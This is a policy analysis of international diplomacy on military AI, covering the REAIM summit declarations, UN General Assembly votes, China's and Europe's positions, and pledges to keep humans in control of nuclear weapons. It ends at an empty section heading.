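A single government can block a decision in the CCW, but not at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where each government decides whether to endorse the final text, or in the UN General Assembly, which adopts resolutions by majority vote. A government's choices in these two forums are therefore better evidence of what it wants than its silence at the CCW in Geneva, where it can let Russia object. China's choices have been mixed. On 1 December 2025 it voted with Europe for a General Assembly resolution on military AI that the United States and Russia voted against. Nine weeks later, at the REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, it declined to endorse a declaration that most EU governments supported.

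### From The Hague to A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits to discuss every military use of AI, including the decision-support software that the CCW talks leave out. Each summit has ended with a declaration that is not legally binding.

| Summit | Declaration | Endorsements | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 states | Yes | Yes |
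| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 states | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 states at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

The first two totals come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). For A Coruña, which 85 states attended, the later total is the number of names on the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). (A Reuters report in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) has China staying out of both earlier declarations. That is wrong about The Hague, where China did sign.)

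The Hague declaration was easy to sign because almost any army could endorse it without changing its practices. Governments agreed to use military AI in line with their international legal obligations and to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions. They invited each other to write national strategies and warned that an army could suffer from adopting AI too early or too late.

The wording became more specific in Seoul. The governments there added human judgement and control over the use of force to the earlier language about responsibility. They referred to human rights law as well as humanitarian law, recommended legal reviews and confidence-building measures, and included a sentence on keeping humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons.

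The governments that signed at A Coruña endorsed twenty principles, most of them about how a state should organise its own armed forces. According to Dawn, they affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command. They stressed risk assessment, thorough testing, and training for operators. They also encouraged sharing information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security", so each government can decide how much to reveal.

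The sentence on nuclear weapons could be an obvious reason for China's refusal to sign in 2024, but it cannot explain China's refusal to sign the A Coruña declaration in 2026. RSIS notes that this declaration leaves out human control over nuclear weapons, although the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that grew out of the first summit, had recommended a binding agreement on it. The governments also left out the commission's recommendations for a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts.

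The two declarations that China refused are also both more specific than the Hague text about what an army should do before it uses AI and who should control it. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute who advised on the summit process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. This explanation fits China's record, although Afina was not speaking about China in particular.

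### Why China stopped signing

China has not given an official reason for its refusal at A Coruña. According to the foreign ministry's account of the summit, translated by Geopolitechs, the head of the delegation, Li Chijiang, repeated principles from China's position papers. These principles overlap heavily with those in the declaration. Li also said that the United Nations should play its "due role" in building rules on the basis of broad consensus.

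A fuller explanation came from Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*, a newspaper run by the Communist Party's committee in the capital. Jin's arguments, which do not have the authority of a ministry statement, were roughly these:

- "Responsible use" is too vague, and some provisions may contain an ideological bias.
- Nothing in the declaration offsets the lead of the countries that developed military AI first, so it could entrench Western dominance.
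- China is catching up quickly and needs room to develop and deploy its own systems.
- Nobody can easily verify such rules, so a country that keeps them may lose out to one that cheats.
- General principles do little about specific dangers such as autonomous weapons or a machine's misjudgement in battle.

The first argument is weak because Li also spoke of using military AI "responsibly", China had endorsed the Hague declaration on responsible use, and in December 2025 it voted for a UN resolution containing similar language. The complaint about vagueness is also hard to reconcile with the worry that the declaration would hold China back. The two are compatible only if Beijing expects other governments to apply vague principles selectively against it, which is possible.

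The third argument is more convincing because it agrees with what Chinese leaders say about building up the PLA. However, Jin applies it unevenly, seeing an attempt to preserve dominance when the United States declines to sign in order to keep its freedom to develop weapons, but calling it protecting sovereignty and security when China declines for much the same reason.

Li's remark about the United Nations suggests that the choice of forum also mattered. In early 2023 no UN process dealt with military AI as a whole, so the summit was the only place to discuss it. By 2026 the General Assembly had taken up the subject. RSIS considers it misleading to blame the UN process for the disagreement at A Coruña, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsor the UN resolutions and intend them to complement the summits. This is a fair account of the sponsors' aims, but a government can still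 prefer the UN, where every state has a vote and doesn't need an invitation from the summit hosts.

China prefers to work through the UN but still attends meetings in Europe. It endorsed a declaration in The Hague, and after refusing to endorse one in Seoul, it still sent a senior official to Spain to explain its policy. European governments can evidently get China to come and talk at their own events, but they have not recently persuaded it to sign anything there.

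### The quarrel between America and Europe

The United States endorsed the first two declarations but not the third. Several people who attended the A Coruña summit told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. According to RSIS, the disputes that winter included fears that the United States might annex Greenland, a Danish territory, and older disagreements over the war in Ukraine and European regulation of American technology companies.

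Twenty-two of the EU's 27 members are on the Spanish list, as are the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The missing members are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. The first four border Russia and rely heavily on American military support, so they may not have wanted to annoy Washington.

Their earlier votes make this less certain. All five co-sponsored the General Assembly's military AI resolution in December 2025, according to Bruun and colleagues, although the United States voted against it. A year before that, Poland and the Baltic states abstained on a resolution on autonomous weapons that the United States supported. In both votes they departed from the American position. The Greenland dispute may have made them more cautious by February, but they may equally have disliked a declaration with more specific advice for armies that are rearming against Russia.

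Ruben Brekelmans, defence minister of the Netherlands, which founded the summits, described limiting military AI as a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will ignore them. He treats China as a government to persuade, but he also told Reuters that "Russia and China are moving very fast" and concluded that Europe had to develop military AI faster while continuing to work on responsible use.

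The American refusal also gave China an opportunity to side with most of Europe against Washington by endorsing the declaration. Endorsement would have created no legal obligations, and many Europeans doubted their main ally that month. China did not endorse it, perhaps because Beijing thought that 35 signatures were too few to matter. The quarrel between Europe and the United States was not enough to bring China closer to the European position.

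### How governments voted in New York

General Assembly resolutions on these subjects are non-binding recommendations. Austria has led one series, on autonomous weapons, since 2023, and the Netherlands and South Korea have sponsored the other, on AI in the military domain, since 2024. A committee on disarmament votes on each draft in the autumn, and the full Assembly then votes, usually in December. The table gives the final votes in the order for, against and abstaining.

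| Resolution | Result | China | EU members | United Kingdom | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous weapons**, 78/241 (2023) | 152–4–11 | Abstained | For | For | For | Against |
| **Autonomous weapons**, 79/62 (2024) | 166–3–15 | Abstained | For, except Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania, which abstained | For | For | Against |
| **Autonomous weapons**, 80/57 (2025) | 164–6–7 | Abstained | For, except Poland, which abstained | For | Against | Against |
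| **Military AI**, 79/239 (2024) | 159–2–5 | For | For | For | For | Against |
| **Military AI**, 80/58 (2025) | 167–5–5 | For | For | For | Against | Against |

The names for 2024 come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), and those for 2025 from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Both sources list only the states that voted against or abstained, so a few governments counted here as "for" may have missed the vote.

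Austria's resolutions on autonomous weapons have kept a very large majority through four years of campaigning, but support has barely changed. The earlier texts won 164 votes in committee in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. The latest won 163 in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots. The main military powers outside Europe are still not part of the majority.

The table also shows that the United States voted with Europe on all three resolutions in 2023 and 2024, but against both resolutions in 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to the presidency. In explaining the vote on autonomous weapons, American diplomats objected to language that CCW members had not agreed to and to praise for UN consultations in New York, which they had found unhelpful, according to UN Transcripts. On the military AI resolution, a delegate said the United States would "reject any and all efforts by the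 UN to assert control over AI", though it was willing to discuss the subject with other countries outside the UN. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects this position with Trump's call for the United States to win a race for global dominance in AI.

Europe now votes with China more reliably than with the United States on military AI at the UN. This pattern is based on only two resolutions, however, and the American vote could change again with the next president.

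### What China's votes meant

China explained its 2025 vote on autonomous weapons to the committee but not its vote on military AI, according to the lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). China therefore supported resolution 80/58, on military AI, without publicly saying which parts it liked. Its views have to be inferred from the contents of the resolutions and its statements elsewhere.

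In late October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated China's position from the 2023 vote that the CCW is the most appropriate forum for discussing autonomous weapons. But a preference for the CCW does not by itself explain an abstention. Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons* reports that Australia, South Korea and the United States were equally protective of the CCW in 2023, and none of them abstained or voted against. The Assembly's 2025 resolution even urged CCW members to finish their own work.

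The 2025 resolution added that this work should be done "with a view to future negotiations". That is hard to reconcile with China's condition that negotiations wait until the time is ripe, which probably explains its abstention better than the choice of forum does. Other governments also had reservations about the paragraph. When the Assembly voted on it separately, five states voted against it and 14 abstained, twice as many as abstained on the resolution as a whole.

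China may also have disliked moving the debate to New York. The 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons led to two days of consultations there in May 2025. Bruun and colleagues count 96 participating states, many of which welcomed discussing subjects that the CCW neglects, such as police use of these weapons and their spread to armed groups. The secretary-general and the president of the ICRC both called for a treaty at the consultations. Most governments still wanted the CCW to lead, but in the Assembly no single government could have stopped a majority from going further.

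The military AI resolution of 2025 called for much less. Its main new element was a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in 2026, which the UN secretariat expected to cost about $78,000. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), the Dutch delegate describes a "gradual step by step approach" without a "fixed endpoint". China could vote for this without committing to negotiate anything or to change the PLA.

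The vote had some significance because several governments could not accept parts of the resolution. Russia complained of an "exclusively Western approach" built on the concept of responsible use and objected to the favourable mention of the REAIM summits. Iran called responsible application an ambiguous notion and thought it premature to claim that the laws of war apply fully to AI. Russia, the United States and India opposed the inclusion of human rights law. China voted for the resolution with all these disputed provisions in it, which put it noticeably closer to Europe than to Russia, its usual partner.

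It is hard to say how much closer, because a state can vote for a resolution while rejecting part of it. India, for example, voted for the whole text but abstained on the two paragraphs about human rights law, because it does not accept that such law creates obligations in armed conflict. In the final vote on one of these paragraphs, 11 states abstained and one voted against, but the published totals do not name them. European diplomats therefore cannot rely on China's vote for the whole resolution as evidence that it accepts human rights law in war.

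The Europeans gave up little to get such a large majority, but the text is weak on human control. Mexico voted in favour while regretting "resistance" to clear references to such control, and Egypt, another supporter, said it should not appear in a "thinned out manner" where human life is at stake. The resolution's co-sponsors included European governments that insist on human control in their own policies. The omission does not breach their commitments, since nothing in the resolution releases anyone from them, but it would become a problem if governments later treated the wording as the agreed standard.

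### Three days in Geneva

The exchange of views took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 and was open to all UN members, regional organisations, the ICRC, researchers, campaigners and companies. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices. The United States did not attend.

Delegates met soon after a war in which American forces used a targeting system called Maven, from February to April, to help find targets in Iran. Many participants raised familiar concerns about hurried decisions, harm to civilians and unintended escalation.

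The proposals for dealing with this included a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and exchanges of information. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and the participants did not agree on a course of action. Most thought further consultations would be useful, and the South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that governments spend the following months preparing options for the General Assembly.

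Klare mentions neither a Chinese proposal nor a Chinese objection. China and 30 other member states had already sent the secretary-general written views on military AI in 2025, compared with the 73 states that had sent views on autonomous weapons the year before. Bruun and colleagues suggest that governments have less developed positions on military AI as a whole. The exchanges may therefore be more useful to Europe than their small result implies. China has based its position on autonomous weapons on the same five characteristics since 2018, but it has published only general principles on decision-support software, so European diplomats still have a chance to influence the details.

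European governments would need to ask China specific questions. China has agreed in several documents that humans should control relevant weapons, but a targeting system such as Maven is not itself a weapon. The questions could include whether an officer who approves a computer's list of targets has to see the evidence for each one, and how long the officer should have to decide. European armies do not have settled answers either, so both sides would have questions to answer.

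### Votes and armies

A country's vote in the General Assembly is weak evidence of what its military does. The United States voted for the military AI resolution in 2024 and against its successor in 2025, but its forces were developing AI for targeting throughout. The United Kingdom supported all five resolutions while preparing its digital targeting web. China's votes are no better evidence of how Chinese officers approve targets than the United Kingdom's votes are of how British officers do.

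China has endorsed non-binding principles alongside European governments three times since 2023, once in The Hague and twice at the UN. It has withheld support when the principles became more specific about armies, as in Seoul and A Coruña, or pointed towards treaty negotiations, as in Austria's resolutions. A European government that wanted China's support for another general statement could probably get it, most easily at the UN. Such a statement would not limit any weapons, but it would be worth having if it preserved the reference to human rights law, which the United States and Russia now oppose.

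Europeans could use the Assembly's voting procedure to learn more about China's position. Members can demand a separate recorded vote on any paragraph, and they did so 14 times on the military AI resolution in 2025. The Netherlands and South Korea could add a paragraph inviting each government to report to the UN on how it reviews the legality of AI-enabled weapons. Additional Protocol I already requires China and the EU's members to conduct such reviews. If China opposed the paragraph, Europeans would know that it objects even to describing its review procedures.

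There are precedents for such reporting. Governments already submit information on arms transfers to a voluntary UN register, which is the subject of a separate resolution sponsored by the Netherlands. In 2025 the Assembly also adopted a German and Romanian resolution on the transparency of military spending without a vote, according to Reaching Critical Will, so neither China nor any other country called for one. A Chinese report on weapons reviews might be brief and flattering, but it would describe the PLA's own procedures, which China's position papers have so far avoided. Outsiders could compare it with procurement notices and later reports. European governments would have to publish their own reports too.

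## Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and major attacks

In September 2024 China declined to endorse the REAIM declaration in Seoul. One sentence in the declaration repeated the wording of a 2022 promise by the United Kingdom, France and the United States to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions and the actions that inform them. Two months later, in a meeting with the American president, Joe Biden, Xi Jinping accepted human control over the decision only. China may therefore have declined in Seoul partly because the wording there was broader. The United Kingdom, France and China have made overlapping promises in separate documents.

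### Where AI can enter nuclear command

Nuclear command begins with early warning from satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines and radars that track objects above the horizon. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the alert. A neural network might have recognised the reflection, but it might also have been wrong about something else with high confidence, since its developers would have had no data from a real nuclear attack to train it on.

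At the next stage, analysis, software can combine a satellite warning with radar tracks, intercepted messages and bomber movements, estimate how likely an attack is, and list possible responses. This carries the same risk of automation bias as decision support for conventional targets. Klare reports that experts, including former military officials, also worry that false or corrupted data could "poison" the system and lead to a hasty launch. AI can also reroute messages around damaged parts of a communications network or detect intruders, but a mistake there could delay an order, including an order to stop.

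The Soviet Union partly automated the last stage, the launch decision. Its Perimeter system of the 1980s was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. Once commanders had activated it in a crisis, it checked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for a loss of contact with the general staff. If it found both, a few officers in a bunker could order the launch. The designers had considered a version without the officers and rejected it. Britain addresses the same problem by having each new prime minister write letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government.

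Governments find it easiest to make promises about the launch decision, because no leader wants to hand it to a machine and a promise to keep it reveals nothing about equipment. Promises about early warning are harder, because armies want AI there to catch what a person may miss, and they keep the performance of their sensors very secret. But a leader who has ten minutes to decide depends almost entirely on early warning. If software reports with 97% confidence that missiles are coming, and no analyst has time to check, the leader still formally decides but has little basis for disagreeing.

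### The 2022 and 2024 promises

In a working paper for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United Kingdom, France and the United States promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons. The treaty, signed in 1968, recognises these three countries, China and Russia as the five nuclear-weapon states.

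This is a political declaration, and nobody can check whether the three governments keep it. Its most valuable word is "informing", because it extends the promise to the warning and analysis that come before a launch. "Involvement" is much weaker, since an officer who only watches a screen could be said to be involved. The three governments also decide for themselves which actions are critical. But the promise has outlasted a change of US president. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the UN in October 2025 for all three countries, repeats it almost word for word.

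After Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House announced that they had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government included the same point in its own account. The pledge's main strength is that both governments published it, but they did not sign a joint document or define control. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country could leave early warning entirely to software without breaking it.

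China had suspended arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan. Xi could evidently make this promise while his diplomats refused to discuss nuclear forces, which suggests that he gave up little by making it and that a bad relationship need not prevent such a promise.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it:

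- "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes.
- The technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first version would apply to a Patriot battery in auto-fire mode, but the other two probably would not. Those two would also let each army decide what counts as major. All three require a human to be involved, but not to be in control. Reuters quotes no remarks about nuclear weapons, though any nuclear strike would presumably count as a major action.

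Beijing did not confirm any of these versions in its published account of the meeting. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions. Xi's words are broad enough to include them, but they were not new. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) found the same phrase in China's account of Xi's visit to Washington that September, along with a proposal to prevent the misuse of AI.

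The two governments also gave different accounts of what was said about terminology during the September visit. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A Chinese spokesperson said only that China "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), and Xinhua was still using "artificial intelligence" in November. Bessent may likewise have said that Xi agreed to something when Xi only did not dispute it. Xi may also have agreed, with Beijing preferring not to publicise it. More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans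 in charge of military AI* (2026).

On the day of the summit, Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The same week, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. The US government apparently prefers an understanding between two leaders to a rule that other governments could invoke against it.

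The three promises give different answers in specific cases:

| What happens | 2022: UK, France, US | 2024: Biden and Xi | 2026: Trump and Xi, in Bessent's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer launches a nuclear missile by itself | Breaks the promise | Breaks the promise | Breaks the promise |
| Software reports a nuclear attack, nobody checks, and the leader orders a launch | Breaks the promise, if the warning counts as a critical action | Allowed | Allowed, since a human was involved |
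| An officer approves a computer's list of 200 conventional targets without reading it | Not covered | Not covered | Allowed |
| A drone sinks a patrol boat without anyone's approval | Not covered | Not covered | Depends on whether the promise covers "any" decision or only "major" actions |

None of the three covers the use of AI to find an enemy's nuclear forces. Software that could locate submarines or mobile missile launchers might make a country fear losing its weapons before it could use them, even if humans took every decision on both sides. China has reason to worry about this because its arsenal is much smaller than the American one, and so does the United Kingdom because it keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines.

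### How Europe divided at the United Nations

In autumn 2025 Mexico proposed the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. Austria and Malta co-sponsored the draft, along with El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Kiribati, according to the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions.

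The resolution is a recommendation, but in its main paragraph the Assembly first demanded that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, there be "human control and oversight" over the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, including any parts that use AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish national policies affirming this principle, and called for common understandings and confidence-building measures within existing disarmament forums (RSIS, 2026). It put the subject on the agenda for 2026.

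The United Nations lists the nine opponents as France, the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China abstained, and RSIS notes that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

France explained the three Western powers' vote against the resolution in two sentences, complaining that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI and restating their own promise of human control. The complaint hardly explains a vote against. Japan and India also wanted more attention to the benefits, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), but both abstained. Switzerland voted in favour, although it thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

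France and the United Kingdom may have had other reasons. The Assembly demanded control over entire systems, not just "critical" actions, and asked governments to publish policies on one of their most secret activities. It also presented human control as a temporary measure until nuclear weapons are abolished, and neither country intends to give them up soon. Mexico had tried to meet such concerns. Egypt regretted that the draft had lost much of its ambition and complained that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back".

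China probably also objected to the scope. Xi had accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the resolution covered the sensors and networks that support that decision. China publishes only general principles about its nuclear command, so it probably did not welcome a request for a national policy. By abstaining, it neither endorsed the request nor voted against human control. China's vote was closer to Austria's than the French and British votes were, but this does not show that China would accept more than France or Britain would.

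Non-nuclear Europe was probably divided as well. The UN's summary does not name the 44 countries that abstained on the AI resolution, but NATO members probably made up a large part of them. A resolution supporting the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which most NATO members oppose, received almost the same number of votes in favour that day, with 119 for, 45 against and 12 abstentions. Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands host American nuclear bombs, so voting for an AI text that all three of NATO's nuclear powers opposed would have been awkward for them.

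These countries agree that a human should decide on a nuclear strike. France and the United Kingdom want to keep their nuclear weapons and promise to control them. Austria, Ireland and Malta have joined the ban treaty and see AI as one more reason to get rid of nuclear weapons. In December 2026 the treaty's 75 members called for human control at the end of a conference in New York, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an Indian analysis, lists this divide as one of the main limits of resolution 80/23, along with rivalry between the powers and their uneven commitments.

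### What China, France and the United Kingdom could promise together

In January 2022, China, France and the United Kingdom joined Russia and the United States in affirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The statement did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine the following month and making repeated nuclear threats, but it shows that China will sign a text on nuclear weapons with France and the United Kingdom.

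A joint statement on AI could take a weaker or a stronger form.

The three governments could affirm, as China and the United States did in 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. All three have already accepted this in substance, and the statement would change nothing in their armed forces. But it would give Europe a direct promise from China, which would still stand if a future American president lost interest in the 2024 statement.

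Adding "informing" to the 2024 sentence would extend China's promise to the warning and analysis on which a leader relies. France and the United Kingdom made this broader promise in 2022. China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first does not protect anyone from a false alarm, because a leader who believes that an attack has begun may think that a launch would be retaliation. The US Department of Defense says that China is preparing to launch on warning, before enemy missiles land. If that is right, the quality of the warning matters more in China than in France or the United Kingdom, which can rely on submarines at sea to survive a first strike.

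**Published national policies.** Each government would describe in a page or two how it keeps people in charge, as the General Assembly asked. It could say whether a person always examines the sensor data behind a warning, and whether two different kinds of sensor have to agree. It would not have to publish codes or technical data. Non-nuclear European states would gain most from this version, because they could hold France and the United Kingdom, as well as China, to their published policies.

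The second version seems the most sensible aim. France and the United Kingdom would only repeat what they have already promised, and China would have to change its position by one word. If China refused, the first version would still be available.

Secrecy would make it difficult to agree on what "informing" covers. Officials would have to discuss how a warning reaches the leader, and an enemy who knew that could try to block or falsify it. Chinese strategists have long seen secrecy as a way to protect a smaller arsenal. SIPRI estimated in 2025 that China had about 600 warheads, more than France (about 290) and Britain (about 225) combined, but far fewer than the United States or Russia. China, France and Britain could reduce the problem with a general definition, for example that a person must assess any warning before it reaches the leader. They would have to trust each other to apply it,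 because nobody could inspect the software.

China might also ask for something in return, probably at least a mention of its July 2024 proposal that the five nuclear-weapon states negotiate a treaty on no first use. France and the United Kingdom have never accepted no first use. The United Kingdom deliberately leaves unclear when it would use nuclear weapons, and France reserves the right to use them in defence of its vital interests. Poland and the Baltic states, which fear a conventional Russian attack, want Moscow to remain uncertain whether one would bring a nuclear response. Europe would lose much more by conceding this point than it would gain from China's promise.

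France and the United Kingdom also have demands. In the statement that repeated their promise of human control, they and the United States accused "one nuclear-weapon State", meaning China, of a "significant and opaque" build-up and urged it to stop making material for warheads. The complaint is reasonable, but if the two European countries insisted on an answer before discussing AI, they would probably get neither an answer nor a discussion. They could keep the subjects separate, as Biden and Xi did in 2024.

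A joint statement would be compatible with European commitments if it dealt only with nuclear weapons and required human control. It should also state that a human order alone does not make a nuclear strike lawful. Zimbabwe made a similar point at the UN when it denied that its vote for resolution 80/23 was a "license" to use such weapons. Austria would surely want the same assurance.

Bessent's wording would be a bad model for European governments. Agreeing that humans need only be "involved" in "major" operations would fall short of the EU's position that people must decide whether to use lethal force and must control the weapons they use. It would also imply that a machine may carry out a minor attack alone.

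### Whether such promises are worth having

Critics can argue that these pledges forbid something that nobody intends to do. France, the United Kingdom and the United States described human control as long-standing policy when they promised it. India told the UN that humans would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons, but saw no need to support the resolution. None of the promises is publicly known to have led a government to change a system. The pledges may do harm if they let leaders claim to have dealt with AI and nuclear weapons while installing AI in early-warning systems, where the danger is greater.

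Defenders reply that intentions can change. Missiles are getting faster, and a government that feared losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war might reconsider automatic retaliation. The Soviet Union came close to building such a system with Perimeter. A public promise would not stop a determined leader, but generals and allies could cite it against the plan. This is a fair argument for a minimum standard, though it is weakened because Russia, which inherited Perimeter, has not joined any of the three promises.

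Defenders also hope that a promise will open a channel for more detailed talks, but there is little evidence of this so far. The 2024 sentence led to no public agreement on what human control means. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety, but that was almost two years later, and it is not clear that its officials will discuss nuclear command. In July 2026 Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) quoted a foreign ministry spokesman who promised to implement the leaders' "important consensus" on AI but did not say how.

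On balance, the critics are right that the existing promises have achieved little, but this is a reason to ask for more from the next one rather than refuse it. France and the United Kingdom would give up almost nothing by signing a nuclear statement with China, provided they made no concessions on no first use or export controls in exchange. They should ask for the statement to include a follow-up meeting, with a date and a short list of questions. One question could be what each country's officers are supposed to do when the software reports an attack and a person doubts it, as Petrov did.

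## Direct talks between China and Europe

China and Europe have several channels through which they could discuss military AI. They signed a declaration on arms control in 2004, their officials hold yearly consultations on security and defence, and European leaders and ministers often travel to Beijing. But the EU's accounts of its most recent summit and security consultations with China do not mention military AI. In four meetings in 2024 and 2025, however, experts discussed cases in which AI could start or worsen a conflict that neither side wanted.

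### Official channels

The EU and China signed their Joint Declaration on Non-proliferation and Arms Control in The Hague in December 2004, when relations were much warmer. At the same summit, EU leaders told China they would work towards lifting their arms embargo, but they have never lifted it. The declaration is political and not legally binding. Diplomats at the time worried mainly about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. Bauer and Wu see the declaration as a sign of common ground and want the EU and China to build on it, but the two sides have not yet extended it to AI.

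China took a more binding step in 2020, when it joined the Arms Trade Treaty. The treaty forbids members to export weapons if they know the buyer would use them for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases, members must assess the risk of serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law before approving a sale. All EU states and the United Kingdom belong to the treaty, but the United States signed it without ratifying it. The rules cover an armed drone that counts as a combat aircraft, whether or not it uses AI, but probably do not cover targeting software sold by itself. Each government judges its own exports and may leave sensitive sales out of its yearly report. Even so, European diplomats could cite China's legal duty to consider human rights in arms sales when they discuss exports of autonomous weapons.

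The best official setting for such a discussion is probably the consultations on security and defence, because a serving Chinese general attends them. Benedikta von Seherr-Thoss, who heads the EEAS's work on peace, security and defence, chaired the fifteenth round with Major General Guo in Brussels on 24 March 2026. According to the EEAS, they discussed Ukraine, Iran, the East and South China Seas and the Taiwan Strait, and also had an opportunity to discuss non-proliferation, disarmament and space security. The EEAS does not mention AI, which the officials may have raised under disarmament, but it was apparently not important enough to name separately, as space was.

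The EU (2025) press release on the leaders' summit in Beijing on 24 July 2025 also has nothing on AI. The leaders discussed the war in Ukraine, trade, rare earths, cyberattacks and human rights, and their only joint statement was about climate change. The meeting was tense from the start. Xi had refused to travel to Brussels, although protocol required it, and the two sides cut the summit from two days to one, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2025).

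There seems to have been no leaders' summit in 2026. Officials had planned a dialogue on digital matters in Beijing for 23 June, but it did not take place. Bermingham reported in *Have trade tensions scuppered EU-China talks ahead of tough Brussels decisions?* that they had no new date. Beijing cancelled the dialogue abruptly, according to a *Financial Times* story summarised in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *EU-China dialogue on digital issues postponed*. Beijing also called off a visit by Olof Skoog, a senior EU diplomat who was to prepare a possible trip by the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas.

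China and the EU seem able to keep to a timetable when enough money is at stake. On 29 June, six days after the cancelled digital meeting, China's commerce minister and the EU's trade commissioner opened a new series of trade consultations in Brussels, according to MOFCOM's *Joint press statement of the China-EU Trade and Investment Consultations (TIC)* (2026). Global Times' *China, EU reach 16-point consensus on areas including trade, investment, export controls* (2026) reports that they met again in October and agreed to hold a video meeting in January and a third full meeting in March 2027.

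### Berlin, Paris and London

National governments have their own channels. Stec's *Resilient engagement playbook*, an analysis for the Berlin think tank MERICS, names France, Germany, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom as the European countries with the most active high-profile engagement with China over six years.

France has issued the most joint statements with China, including one on AI governance in May 2024. The two governments based it on "the principle of AI for the common good", which is too broad to commit either military to anything. The United Kingdom has revived dialogues with China on finance and trade and planned to restart a joint commission on science, technology and innovation. It also signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety with China and others in 2023, but that declaration concerned advanced civilian models.

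Germany and China hold a regular dialogue, officially on "diplomacy and security". Foreign ministers Wang Yi and Johann Wadephul held its ninth round in Beijing on 7 December 2026. Li (2026), in *China, Germany hold 9th round of strategic dialogue*, notes that Germany's chancellor and president had visited China earlier in the year. A Chinese state website's report, *China und Deutschland führen strategischen Dialog über Diplomatie und Sicherheit* (2026), covers trade, supply chains, multilateralism and Germany's one-China policy, but not AI or arms control. Wadephul may have raised subjects that the Chinese side chose not to publicise.

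Chinese ministers bring up AI with Europeans as a field for business. In July 2026 Wang told the Danish king that China was ready to cooperate more closely on the green economy, innovation and AI (Chen and Ma, 2026, *China, Europe ramp up engagements amid complex trade ties*). European governments that want to discuss targeting software will probably have to raise the subject themselves.

### Four meetings of experts

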